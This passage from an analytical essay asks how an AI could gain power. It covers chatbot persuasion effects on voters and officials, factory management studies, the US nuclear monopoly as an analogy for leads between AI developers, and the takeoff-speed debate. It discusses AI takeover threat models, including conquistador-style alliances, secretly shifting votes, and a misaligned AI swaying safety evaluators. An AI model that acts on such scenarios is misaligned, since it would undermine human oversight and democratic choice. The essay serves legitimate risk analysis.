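Rarity only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users whose conversations offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many of these remarks as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

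Some users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were a little less willing to keep using it. If a company made its chatbot argue harder, it might persuade more people, but it would lose more customers and make the bias easier for outside auditors to find. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade.

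### From a conversation to an electorate

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured this by advertising on Meta's social networks, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

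In one survey experiment, a conversation increased support for an immigration policy by about 13 points, and about 5 points of that increase (about 38 percent) remained five weeks later.

Suppose a campaign uses such a chatbot before a vote on a policy, in an electorate of 10 million, and its opponent replies with the same chatbot. If the opponent persuaded just as many people, the two campaigns would cancel out, but suppose it starts late and wins back only 80 percent of the first campaign's gain. The first column of the table uses the response rate from the advertisement, and the second shows the result if half of all voters had the conversation.

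| | Voters recruited by advertisement | Half of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Effect straight after the conversation | 13 points | 13 points |
| Share of voters who have it | 0.9 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 38 percent | 38 percent |
| Share left after the opponent replies | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Gain across the electorate | 0.009 points | 0.49 points |
| Votes gained | About 900 | About 49,000 |

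The same conversation produces more than fifty times as many votes in the second column, only because more people have it. A model twice as persuasive would only double either result. In an American presidential election, the initial effect would also be closer to 4 points than 13, which would reduce the second column to about 15,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would be as effective in real life as in a survey, while the advertisements would keep only 1 percent of their effect. The typical expert they consulted expected advertisements to keep 14 percent. By that estimate, advertisements could persuade a voter for about $7, much less than the chatbot.

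### When both sides have the same AI

The share left after the opponent replies is the least certain number in the table, because none of these experiments had a second AI argue the other side. Subtracting one campaign's effect from the other's may even overstate the first campaign's remaining advantage. Kalla and Broockman cite research in which people who heard both sides of a debate were much less affected by how either side presented it. If that holds for conversations with AI, two equally good chatbots would leave most voters' views unchanged.

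In Kalla and Broockman's study, the contact itself had almost no effect. A rival campaign's reply can't explain the near-zero result, because the rival couldn't have aimed only at the voters whom the researchers had randomly chosen to contact. Any reply would have reached both the contacted voters and the comparison group.

Opposing campaigns cancel out only if they can reach the same voters. Personal AI assistants make this harder, because the company that owns one takes part in private conversations that no rival can join. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the company would not have to buy their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to the best models, the companies that supply them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

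The experiment with the biased assistant suggests roughly how many votes an owner could secretly shift. If half of the 10 million voters used the assistant and its hidden arguments shifted 1 percent of their votes, that would be 50,000 votes. But the experiment can't rule out that the effect is zero, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive questions. People also rarely ask for a voting recommendation. Such requests made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026.

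Still, very few votes decide some elections. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Even the 900 votes in the first column would have reversed that result. But nobody could have known beforehand that Florida would be so close, so a campaign relying on such a small effect would have to operate in many places and hope that the result in one of them was close enough. A larger operation would give journalists, auditors and opponents more chances to discover it.

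### Persuading a few officials

Reaching enough people is hardly a problem for someone who needs to persuade only a handful. Suppose a committee of nine is about to reject a proposal by five votes to four. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of changing the mind of each of the five opponents, independently of the others, the chance that at least one switches is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 percent

The 10 percent is a guess, since the experiments tested members of the public, not officials. Among participants who began by opposing a statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group. But an official usually knows the subject better, has more at stake and can ask colleagues for advice. Knowledge seems to give only partial protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among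 participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

An official who uses an assistant for briefings and drafts would also give it far more chances to persuade them than Velez and colleagues' users did, because the subject of the decision would come up all day. The same applies to people whose job is to check whether an AI is safe, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI might try to sway their judgement.

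This kind of persuasion could lead to power more directly than money or stolen files. The outsider who knew how to run the Bank of Japan lacked only the authority to act, and would have gained it by persuading the governor. The governor could still have changed course if the advice turned out badly or a rival adviser made a better case, unless the decision was irreversible.

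## Better methods that factories and farms leave unused

A factory owner should be easier to persuade than a voter or an official, because the owner profits from good advice and faces competitors. If the argument from efficiency holds anywhere outside financial markets, it should hold for mundane improvements that an experienced visitor could point out and that pay for themselves within a year.

Many economists expected competition to drive badly run firms out of business, so they assumed that any odd practices that survived suited local conditions. On this view, a mill in a poor country might skip quality control because low wages make mending faults cheaper than preventing them. In 2008 researchers began an experiment in India that could test this view.

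### Seventeen weaving firms near Mumbai

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) studied family-owned firms in India that weave cotton cloth. The firms were large for India, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in yearly sales, and had typically been in business for 20 years. The researchers offered 66 firms free advice from an international consulting company. Only 34 were interested, and 17 took part. Firms that refused mostly said that they didn't need help or that their senior managers couldn't spare a day a week.

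The consultants spent a month in each plant, compared its practices with 38 that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, and recommended changes. The changes were basic, such as servicing looms before they broke down, labelling the yarn and keeping the floor tidy. Eleven randomly chosen firms then got four more months of help making the changes. The other six got only the recommendations, though the consultants kept visiting them to collect data.

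The plants had plenty to fix. They held about four months' supply of yarn, including some that nobody knew was there. Most recorded the faults in their cloth, but none had a system for acting on the records, so a bad loom could keep spoiling cloth for weeks. IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary from a research charity, reports that 19 percent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

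In the final analysis, published in 2013, output rose 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rose about 17 percent in the first year. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 a year per plant, roughly doubling. They based this estimate on faults, stocks and output because the owners would not show anyone their accounts. The changes cost less than $3,000 per firm, and the consultants would have charged about $250,000 at market rates. A firm with one improved plant would have recovered both costs in about nine months.

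So low wages had not made the old methods sensible. The consultants also recorded why each plant had not adopted each practice earlier. About 15 percent of the practices were missing because the firm had never heard of them. For slightly over 45 percent, the firm wrongly believed the practice would not be profitable. Like Go professionals before AlphaGo, the owners could compare themselves only with one another. Many said, correctly, that their quality matched that of other local firms, but those firms' quality was also poor.

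The firms invested an average of $880,000 each during the two-year trial, so lack of money doesn't explain much. Lack of time explains more, since the owners already worked 68 hours a week. Some put off changes for months after agreeing they were worthwhile, which Bloom and colleagues compare to African farmers' delays in buying fertiliser. They compare the firms' ignorance of good methods to what other researchers found among pineapple growers in Ghana.

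### Nine years later

The researchers went back in 2017. The table gives the average share of the 38 practices that plants were using.

| | Before the trial | End of the trial | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that got the full help | 25 percent | 60 percent | 46 percent |
| Plants that got only recommendations | 28 percent | 40 percent | 32 percent |

Both groups had dropped some of the practices, though fewer than the researchers and consultants had predicted. Since before the trial, looms per worker in the advised firms had risen by about 51 percent relative to the comparison firms, which implies about 35 percent more output per worker. These estimates are rough because they come from only 17 firms. Advised plants usually dropped a practice because a new plant manager had arrived. One advised firm was closing because its owner had died without close male relatives and the land was worth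 more as housing.

Owners had copied the new practices to their other plants, which had caught up by 2017. But the practices hardly spread from one firm to another. More than 100 other plants around Mumbai had, on average, not changed their practices between 2008 and 2011, and Bloom and colleagues found no comparison firm that reported learning from an advised one. Investors' trading had removed most of the return on published stock predictors within years of their learning about them, whereas neighbouring firms mostly failed to adopt practices worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year over nine years.

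### The football makers of Sialkot

Weak competition is a less plausible explanation for unused methods in Sialkot, Pakistan, than in India's protected cloth market, because Sialkot's football makers export nearly everything they produce and face stiff foreign competition. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, counted 135 firms there, which together made about 30 million balls a year.

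A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, and even experienced cutters were wasting 20 to 24 percent of each sheet. The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find a better layout, without success. Then one of the researchers noticed a different layout in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory and designed a new die with an architect. They learned only afterwards that mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990 and that Wikipedia's article on pentagons included a picture of it.

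The new die gets about 272 pentagons out of a sheet instead of about 250. At the median firm it cuts the material cost of a pentagon by 6.76 percent. Pentagons use about a third of the material, and material is about 45 percent of the cost of a ball, so the total saving is

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.010

or 1 percent of costs. Slower cutting takes back about 0.15 percentage points, even if the cutter needs twice as long for the pentagons. What remains is equal to about a tenth of the median firm's profit, and it covers the cost of switching in around six weeks.

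In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to start using it quickly. Fifteen months later only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. When the researchers asked the others why they hadn't, the most common answer was that the workers resisted.

The workers had a good reason to oppose the new die. More than 90 percent of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning. The owner would save on leather while the cutter earned less. So some cutters told their bosses that the die was no good, and the bosses, who did not cut panels themselves, believed them. One firm that had received nothing from the researchers bought 40 of the dies. It was among the largest in the city, and it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a bonus.

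The researchers ran a second experiment on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded every firm about the die, and in about half they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's pay, for showing the owner that they could work with it. Leaving out firms that already used the die, 5 of the 13 firms with the offer adopted it within six months, compared with none of the 13 firms without the offer. If the offer had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters being in the group with the offer would have been about 2 percent.

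Any owner could have paid those bonuses, which cost $270 in total, while the median saving was $413 a month. Atkin and colleagues can't tell whether the owners hadn't thought of the idea or whether changing how people were paid seemed like too much trouble for a gain of 1 percent. In both cases, the owners relied for information on the people who stood to lose from the new method.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

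It would be comforting to think that this happens only in poor countries. But Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, reports large gaps within narrow American industries, such as the making of saw blades. Syverson compared the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in each industry with the plant at the 10th. The average difference in the logarithm of productivity was 0.651, and

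e^0.651 ≈ 1.92

so the better plant got almost twice as much out of the same measured inputs.

Some of that is surely not waste. Two plants in the same industry may make different things, although the gaps are about as wide for cement and block ice, which vary little from plant to plant. Bad data are a bigger worry. In *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, Rotemberg and White (2021) compared American factories' original census responses with the cleaned version that most economists use, and found considerably wider gaps in the originals. By a standard measure of how well an industry divides its labour and capital among its plants, industries looked about 5 times better in the cleaned data than in the originals in 2002 and 2007, and 50 times better in 2012. A measure this sensitive to cleaning shouldn't carry much weight by itself.

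Management seems to explain a modest part of the gap. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and attributed about a fifth of the spread in productivity to management practices. A fifth of 0.651 is 0.13, or about 14 percent more output, close to what the consultants achieved in India. Forty percent of the variation in practices was between plants of the same company, which can learn what works from its own plants without needing information from rivals.

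People also miss improvements when no boss, worker or rival is involved. Commuters on the London Underground make the same journey hundreds of times a year and keep every minute they save. Yet *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) found that when a strike forced many of them to try other routes, some never went back to their old one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more. The researchers doubt that the effort of searching explains why these commuters hadn't switched earlier, and think that people don't experiment enough in normal times.

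### Why nothing forces the gap to close

Buying an underpriced share pushes its price up, but no similar trade fixes a badly run mill. Most of the Mumbai firms had no publicly traded shares to sell short, and for the rest, a lower share price would not have solved problems such as tools left on the floor.

Selling advice to the owners, the obvious alternative, is hard because owners often get offers from people who promise to save them money, and most of these owners didn't believe they had a problem. A consultant who took a share of the extra profit instead of a fee could have trouble collecting it, because the firms hid their profits from the tax authorities and would presumably hide them from the consultant too.

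That leaves competition, which works a little like arbitrage when a better mill undercuts a worse one and takes its customers. Competition was weak in Indian weaving. A 50 percent tariff kept out Chinese cloth, and the best-run firms could not expand because their owners trusted only relatives with purchasing and money. The owners had reason to be wary, since the courts were so slow that a manager who stole had little to fear. A firm's size correlated much more strongly with the number of brothers and sons its owner had (0.69) than with the quality of its management (0.22). In a policy brief, Bloom (2011) quotes the owner of one of the best-managed firms on why it could not grow: "no sons, no brothers". Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2020) describe this situation as normal in developing countries and model firm growth as limited by the owner's time.

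Stronger competition makes firms adopt better methods faster, but still far more slowly than financial markets move. Bloom notes that American carmakers took at least two decades to understand and adopt Japanese production methods, even while Japanese carmakers were taking their customers. An older study that Atkin and colleagues cite found that half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt technologies that all of them eventually used.

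### What a capable AI would gain

An AI that could read the logbooks of ten thousand factories would find many improvements of this kind with little effort. Getting paid for them would be harder. Suppose it offered its advice to 1,000 firms like those near Mumbai and, as in the trial, about a quarter took part. If each gained $325,000 a year, the total would be about $84 million a year. If the AI could collect a tenth of that, with the owners and their customers keeping the rest, it would have $8.4 million a year, only slightly more than the average yearly sales of one of the Mumbai firms.

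More intelligence would help with persuasion, but perhaps less than one might hope. The Indian owners were persuaded when they saw a change work on a few of their own machines, which took months. In Sialkot, the owner would have had to decide whether to believe the AI or a long-serving cutter.

The AI could also help owners trust their managers. In the advised Indian firms, daily records of stock and output made theft harder to hide, so the owners left more decisions to their plant managers and visited less often. An AI that monitored every purchase might let an owner with no brothers to help manage them run five plants instead of one. That would remove one of the main reasons good firms stayed small, and I expect it would matter more than any particular advice about yarn.

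### Bottlenecks that thinking does not remove

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story in which thinking is no longer scarce but everything else is. A man asks his AI for a plan to take over the world, and it tells him the plan will take at least 15 years. Replacing call centres, advertising and the software industry takes only a few years and brings in trillions of dollars. Dominating the media takes about five years, and gaining quiet control over most policy takes another five. Large organisations still work badly, even when copies of the AI staff them, because the copies diverge as they learn different things. Fusion power needs at least two years of research before anyone can build a plant. For at least ten years, it is cheaper to have humans build things than to replace them with robots.

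Wentworth does not believe the premise and says so. The story is an exercise in assuming that thinking is not the main constraint and seeing what follows, and its numbers are invented. It does isolate the question that matters, which is how far the physical steps can speed up. Take a project that needs six years of thinking and fundraising and four of building and experiments. Making the first part 100 times faster gives

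6/100 + 4 = 4.06 years

and no amount of further cleverness in that part gets it below four. If better planning also made the physical work five times faster, the whole project would take about ten months. (Wentworth's fictional AI expects less than a tenfold speed-up for fusion experiments.)

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. The three then ask whether simulated tests or different rules could make trials faster. They also think AI is much further along on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, than on open-ended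 ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers flatly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

The record of weavers, carmakers and steel firms supports the argument that organisations are slow to adopt better methods. But those organisations were full of people who had to be convinced, and an AI might avoid that by starting a new firm and running it from the first day. Such a firm would not need sons or brothers to manage it, would have no cutters with a piece rate to protect if machines did the cutting, and would not lose its good practices when a plant manager left. This seems to me the best reply to the argument, and the evidence from India and Pakistan rather supports this reply, since most of the obstacles there were about people.

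A new firm still needs land, machines, permits and customers. If it started at the size of one of the Mumbai firms and doubled its sales every year, its annual sales would reach about $7.7 billion after ten years, but rivals and governments would have had a decade to react. Software firms could grow faster because copying the product costs almost nothing.

Robots would relax the physical limits, though Sialkot gives some reason to expect slow adoption here too. A few of the larger firms there already had automatic presses, yet they still cut a substantial share of their panels by hand. Cutting accounts for less than 1 percent of the cost of a ball, so automating it saves little. Stitching makes up about 71 percent of labour costs, and a robot that stitched well would change the industry. Someone would first have to build thousands of these robots, which would require factories, parts and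 electricity. Once robots could do most of that building, growth might become much faster than any in the history of manufacturing, and whoever owned the robots could make weapons as well as footballs. The factories would also be large, stationary and easy for a government to find.

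## Leads between rivals: the American nuclear monopoly and today's AI developers

The value of a head start depends on how long rivals take to catch up and how much the leader can do in the meantime. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Although one bomb could destroy a city, the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading the western sectors of Berlin in 1948.

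### A monopoly with few bombs

The official count of American weapons comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher numbers for the same years. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* includes figures for the Soviet Union.

| Year | United States (Department of Energy) | United States (Gartner) | Soviet Union (CNDP) |
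|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

The United States had few bombs for most of its monopoly, and those it had were hard to use. A well-trained team needed two days to assemble one, and the wartime teams had returned to civilian life. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the force meant to drop the bombs, had only 22 aircraft able to carry them. The Atomic Energy Commission, a separate body, kept the bombs and was so secretive about them that few officers knew what they could do.

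War planners therefore had to guess how many bombs they could use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) recounts that the first joint plan, in 1946, called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine. Planners in 1947 assumed they would have at least 100, but by June 1948 there were barely 50. The Trojan plan of early 1949 required 133 bombs for 70 cities, more than twice the official stockpile at the end of 1948.

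Bomber crews would also have struggled to find their targets. Their maps and photographs were outdated and often inaccurate, and Battle notes that the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949. In January 1949 Strategic Air Command practised on Dayton, Ohio, using maps from 1938, and the average simulated bomb missed by about 10,000 feet, far enough to leave the target standing. Some Soviet targets were also so far away that the crews could not have flown back.

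### Seventy cities would not have ended the war

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the military chiefs what their planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) answered the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. They expected the opening attack in the war plan, Trojan, to take about 30 days, kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they thought that industry could recover, that the Soviet Union would not surrender, and that the bombing would make most of its people more willing to fight. Soviet troops could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would slow them later.

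The committee's results were for an attack in which everything went well. It assumed that every bomb reached its target area, because a separate study was examining how likely that was. It also assumed a typical aiming error of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the error at Dayton.

The committee had two officers each from the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. These services were fighting over a small budget, so rivalry may have influenced the committee's views. The Navy openly doubted that the Air Force could deliver the bombs at all. But an Air Force general headed the committee, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff generally accepted its conclusions, although they considered the psychological predictions only informed opinion. According to Holloway, the next emergency war plan assumed that an attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

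Harmon and colleagues considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and they wanted the United States to be ready to deliver as many as possible. But it could not replace an army. In 1948 the Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions, while the Western countries had fewer than 20. Even under atomic attack, the Soviet Union could have occupied much of Western Europe, which gave it a way to hurt the United States without a bomb of its own.

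### Proposals to use the monopoly

American leaders tried to turn the monopoly into influence. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* holds that President Truman expected it to give the United States a great geopolitical advantage, but Stalin took the bombing of Japan as an act against the Soviet Union. In September 1945 the American Secretary of State reportedly told his Soviet counterpart that unless the stalling stopped, he would "pull an atomic bomb out of" his hip pocket. The threat was not very credible because the United States had just won a war and was sending its soldiers home.

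Others wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had one. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell, the British philosopher, publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945. Many commentators think he aimed to force the Soviet Union into a world government. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, argued that striking first would not be preventive, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already at war.

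Some of the best-known proposals for preventive war came too late, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb and ended the American monopoly. Time's *Background For War* describes the uproar in 1950, when the Secretary of the Navy suggested considering a war of aggression for the sake of peace, and the Air Force suspended a general who had offered to carry out an attack. In 1953 President Eisenhower's advisers included preventive war among three options, but Eisenhower dismissed it, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

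Restraint is part of the reason the United States did not do more with its nuclear monopoly. In 1948 Truman asked for a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, partly because the American people might not allow the bombs to be used for aggression. He also held military spending to about $15 billion a year when the armed services wanted $29 billion. A more ruthless government with a larger budget could have done much more with the same lead.

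By official figures, the American stockpile first exceeded the 133 bombs required by the Trojan war plan sometime in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test. The United States therefore had both a monopoly and enough bombs for its plan for perhaps a few months of its four-year lead, and its own officers doubted that the plan would win the war.

After 1949 the American arsenal grew much faster in absolute terms than the Soviet one, but this growth added less and less to American safety. By the Department of Energy's and CNDP's figures, the United States had 60 times as many weapons as the Soviet Union in 1950 and about 10 times as many in 1953. A country with a tenth of its rival's bombs can still destroy some of that rival's cities, or its allies' cities, if it can deliver the bombs. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) reviews the later American advances,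 such as the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every one.

### How the secret got out

In June 1945 a group of physicists led by James Franck warned the American government that it could not keep its atomic discoveries secret indefinitely. The government kept them secret for about four years. Weapons and Warfare attributes the Soviet Union's rapid progress to hard work, spies and a full description of American methods that the Americans had published. The most notable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project as part of the British team.

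The explosions over Japan in August 1945 also showed other governments that an atomic bomb would work, which no security service could have kept secret. Until then, a government considering a bomb project had to weigh the chance that it would spend a fortune and get nothing. Rivals can learn this kind of information as soon as anyone uses a discovery in public, and they can use it to decide where to spend their money.

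Nobody can measure exactly how much time each of these sources saved. If spying and publication together saved two years, better secrecy would have extended the monopoly to 1951, when the United States had 438 weapons. That might have changed the military estimates a lot. A leak that shortens the lead by two years matters most when the leader's stock of weapons is growing fast.

### Small forces that toppled empires

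The conquest of the Americas seems to be a counterexample. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited the Spanish conquerors Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro as precedents for a takeover by a small group with a modest technological lead. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who was surrounded by his army.

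Historians object that these numbers leave out most of the people who did the fighting. The Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs supplied tens of thousands of soldiers, far more than the Spanish. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege and killed many of its defenders, including the emperor. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the succession, which an epidemic may have set off by killing the previous emperor. The Spanish also took much longer to complete the conquest than the famous scenes suggest, since an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

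Kokotajlo has an answer to part of this. Capable invaders win allies, and an AI could look for discontented groups too. His third example, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years, where disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help.

The answer works better for alliances than for epidemics. But the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight and probably thought they were using the Spanish. The Spanish conquests therefore show how a small force can convert a modest lead into power when its target is already divided and knows little about it. The Soviet Union knew a great deal about the atomic bomb and had a spy among the people building it. AI developers likewise read one another's papers, test one another's products and hire one another's staff.

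### How fast industrial secrets leak

Companies have not kept secrets as well as the builders of the atomic bomb tried to. In a survey of 100 American firms that the economist Edwin Mansfield published in 1985, rivals typically learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Within about a year, they learned in detail how the finished version worked. The information spread as employees changed jobs, suppliers and customers talked, and engineers took products apart.

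A rival may know how something works and still be unable to make it. The economists Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort measured a later step, how long competitors took to enter the market after a new product's first sale. Across 46 products introduced over about a century, that time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. They attributed much of the decline to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between firms.

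Even 3.4 years would be a very long lead in AI, so the figure is not very reassuring by itself. But it may help explain why a company rarely becomes dominant just by being first.

### How far apart the AI developers are

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated the gap at about a year. The field has changed a lot since both estimates, and the gap can differ greatly from the average on particular tasks.

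A comparison of released models also leaves out the models that developers haven't released. Work with unreleased models led to both the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the discovery of the weaknesses in cryptography. The strongest models inside the laboratories are therefore ahead of the public ones, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem nearly level, since both found weaknesses in cryptography at about the same time and published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. This timing is limited evidence, because a company can hold a finished result until a rival announces one, but it rules out a lead of several years on VP versus VNP.

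To see what a lead of a few months is worth, suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and that a follower is *L* months behind on the same path. The leader's capability is then larger by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

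METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would have AI that could complete tasks about 1.35 times as long as its rival's AI could, or 81 minutes instead of an hour. That advantage would help the developer sell software but would hardly enable it to subdue a rival.

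A much larger factor might not be decisive either. Between 1945 and 1949 the American nuclear stockpile doubled about every seven and a half months, so a rival four years behind on the same path would have had one bomb for every 85 American ones. The United States in fact had 170 bombs to the Soviet Union's one, and it still could not dictate terms. To be decisive, the extra capability has to get the leader past some threshold, such as being able to disarm a rival before it can respond.

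The comparison with the bomb is too reassuring in one way. The Americans had a working design in 1945, but they had to make each bomb separately and spent the first three years of their lead building up a stock. An AI developer that has trained a better model can put it on all its computers the same day.

### Do crowded fields still miss things?

Leads stay short if progress comes in small steps that many people can take, but they could become long if one group finds something big that the others have overlooked. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute between these two views to a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose account of inefficient institutions opened the discussion of efficiency.

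Hanson expected AI to change the world the way industry did, through many inventions by different people over decades or longer. Each invention would make others possible. Competitors would copy or buy most of them, so no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human ability to something vastly greater within hours to a few years, so whoever had the first such system might have no equals.

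Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later became the main defender of gradual progress. Christiano's argument is close to the argument from efficiency. When many people are already trying hard to improve something valuable, they pick up the easy gains as they appear, so big jumps are rare. Such jumps happen mostly in neglected areas, where the results start small and attract money before they matter much. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and put the chance of a faster transition at about a third.

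Yudkowsky replies that smooth progress in the ingredients needn't produce smooth progress in the results. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was already close to that point but produced hardly any power. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would not leave a simple, enormous improvement unused for long.

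Go was a test case, and the result partly supported Yudkowsky. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old rate, but it took about five. After allowing for better hardware and some exaggeration in the ratings, Christiano settled on a jump of about ten years. He thought it happened because very few people had been investing in better Go programs.

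That explanation is hard to apply because it isn't clear what counts as the field. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but plenty were working on flight, mostly with balloons and airships. One critic of Christiano points out that almost any breakthrough seems to come from a neglected area if you define the area narrowly enough afterwards. Christiano replies that in large fields a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, so other people notice it and invest in it before it takes the lead.

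The research group AI Impacts examined nearly 40 technological trends to find out how common jumps are. It found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. They included the first atomic bombs and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so a random sample would probably have produced fewer than ten, but the cases they found show that such jumps are possible.

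The atomic bomb is the hardest case for Christiano, who calls it about the limit of what seems plausible. But he notes that it came from a country that accounted for roughly 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, after years of work and tens of billions of dollars in today's money. If the largest jumps usually come from the largest spenders, a newcomer with a clever idea is less likely to make one, and big spenders have more to fear from each other.

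The record of AI in 2026 gives each side some evidence. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had already received a lot of attention. But the partial result in August gave three months' warning to anyone tracking the share of relevant cases known to obey the hypothesis, rather than only whether it had been proved. In hacking, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which was a real jump but far smaller than the century AI Impacts used as its threshold.

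A jump for the whole field doesn't necessarily give one company a lead. If two developers make the same leap within weeks of each other, the world may change abruptly while the balance between them stays the same. This part of Hanson's view has held up best among the leading laboratories. Yudkowsky's point about missed opportunities has also held up, since human experts had overlooked so much in mathematics and software.

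### When a lead grows by itself

A follower who stays six months behind can still fall further behind in capability. Suppose that AI helps to develop better AI, so each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, starting at 12 months. The leader finishes its seventh doubling after about 47 months. The follower, on the same path but six months later, has then completed about 5.3 doublings, so the leader's advantage is

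2^(7 − 5.3) ≈ 3.3

Six months into the race, when the follower was just starting, it was only 1.4. The lead became more valuable because both companies were speeding up. The gap in months never changed, and neither company made a discovery that the other missed.

The gap in months may also grow if the leader alone can use its best model for research. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a million times faster than people and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He argues that it would be odd to expect them to take the usual year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. Christiano accepts that AI will speed up its own development, but expects AI that is mediocre at this to come before AI that is excellent at it. Other companies would then have similar tools by the time AI sped up development dramatically.

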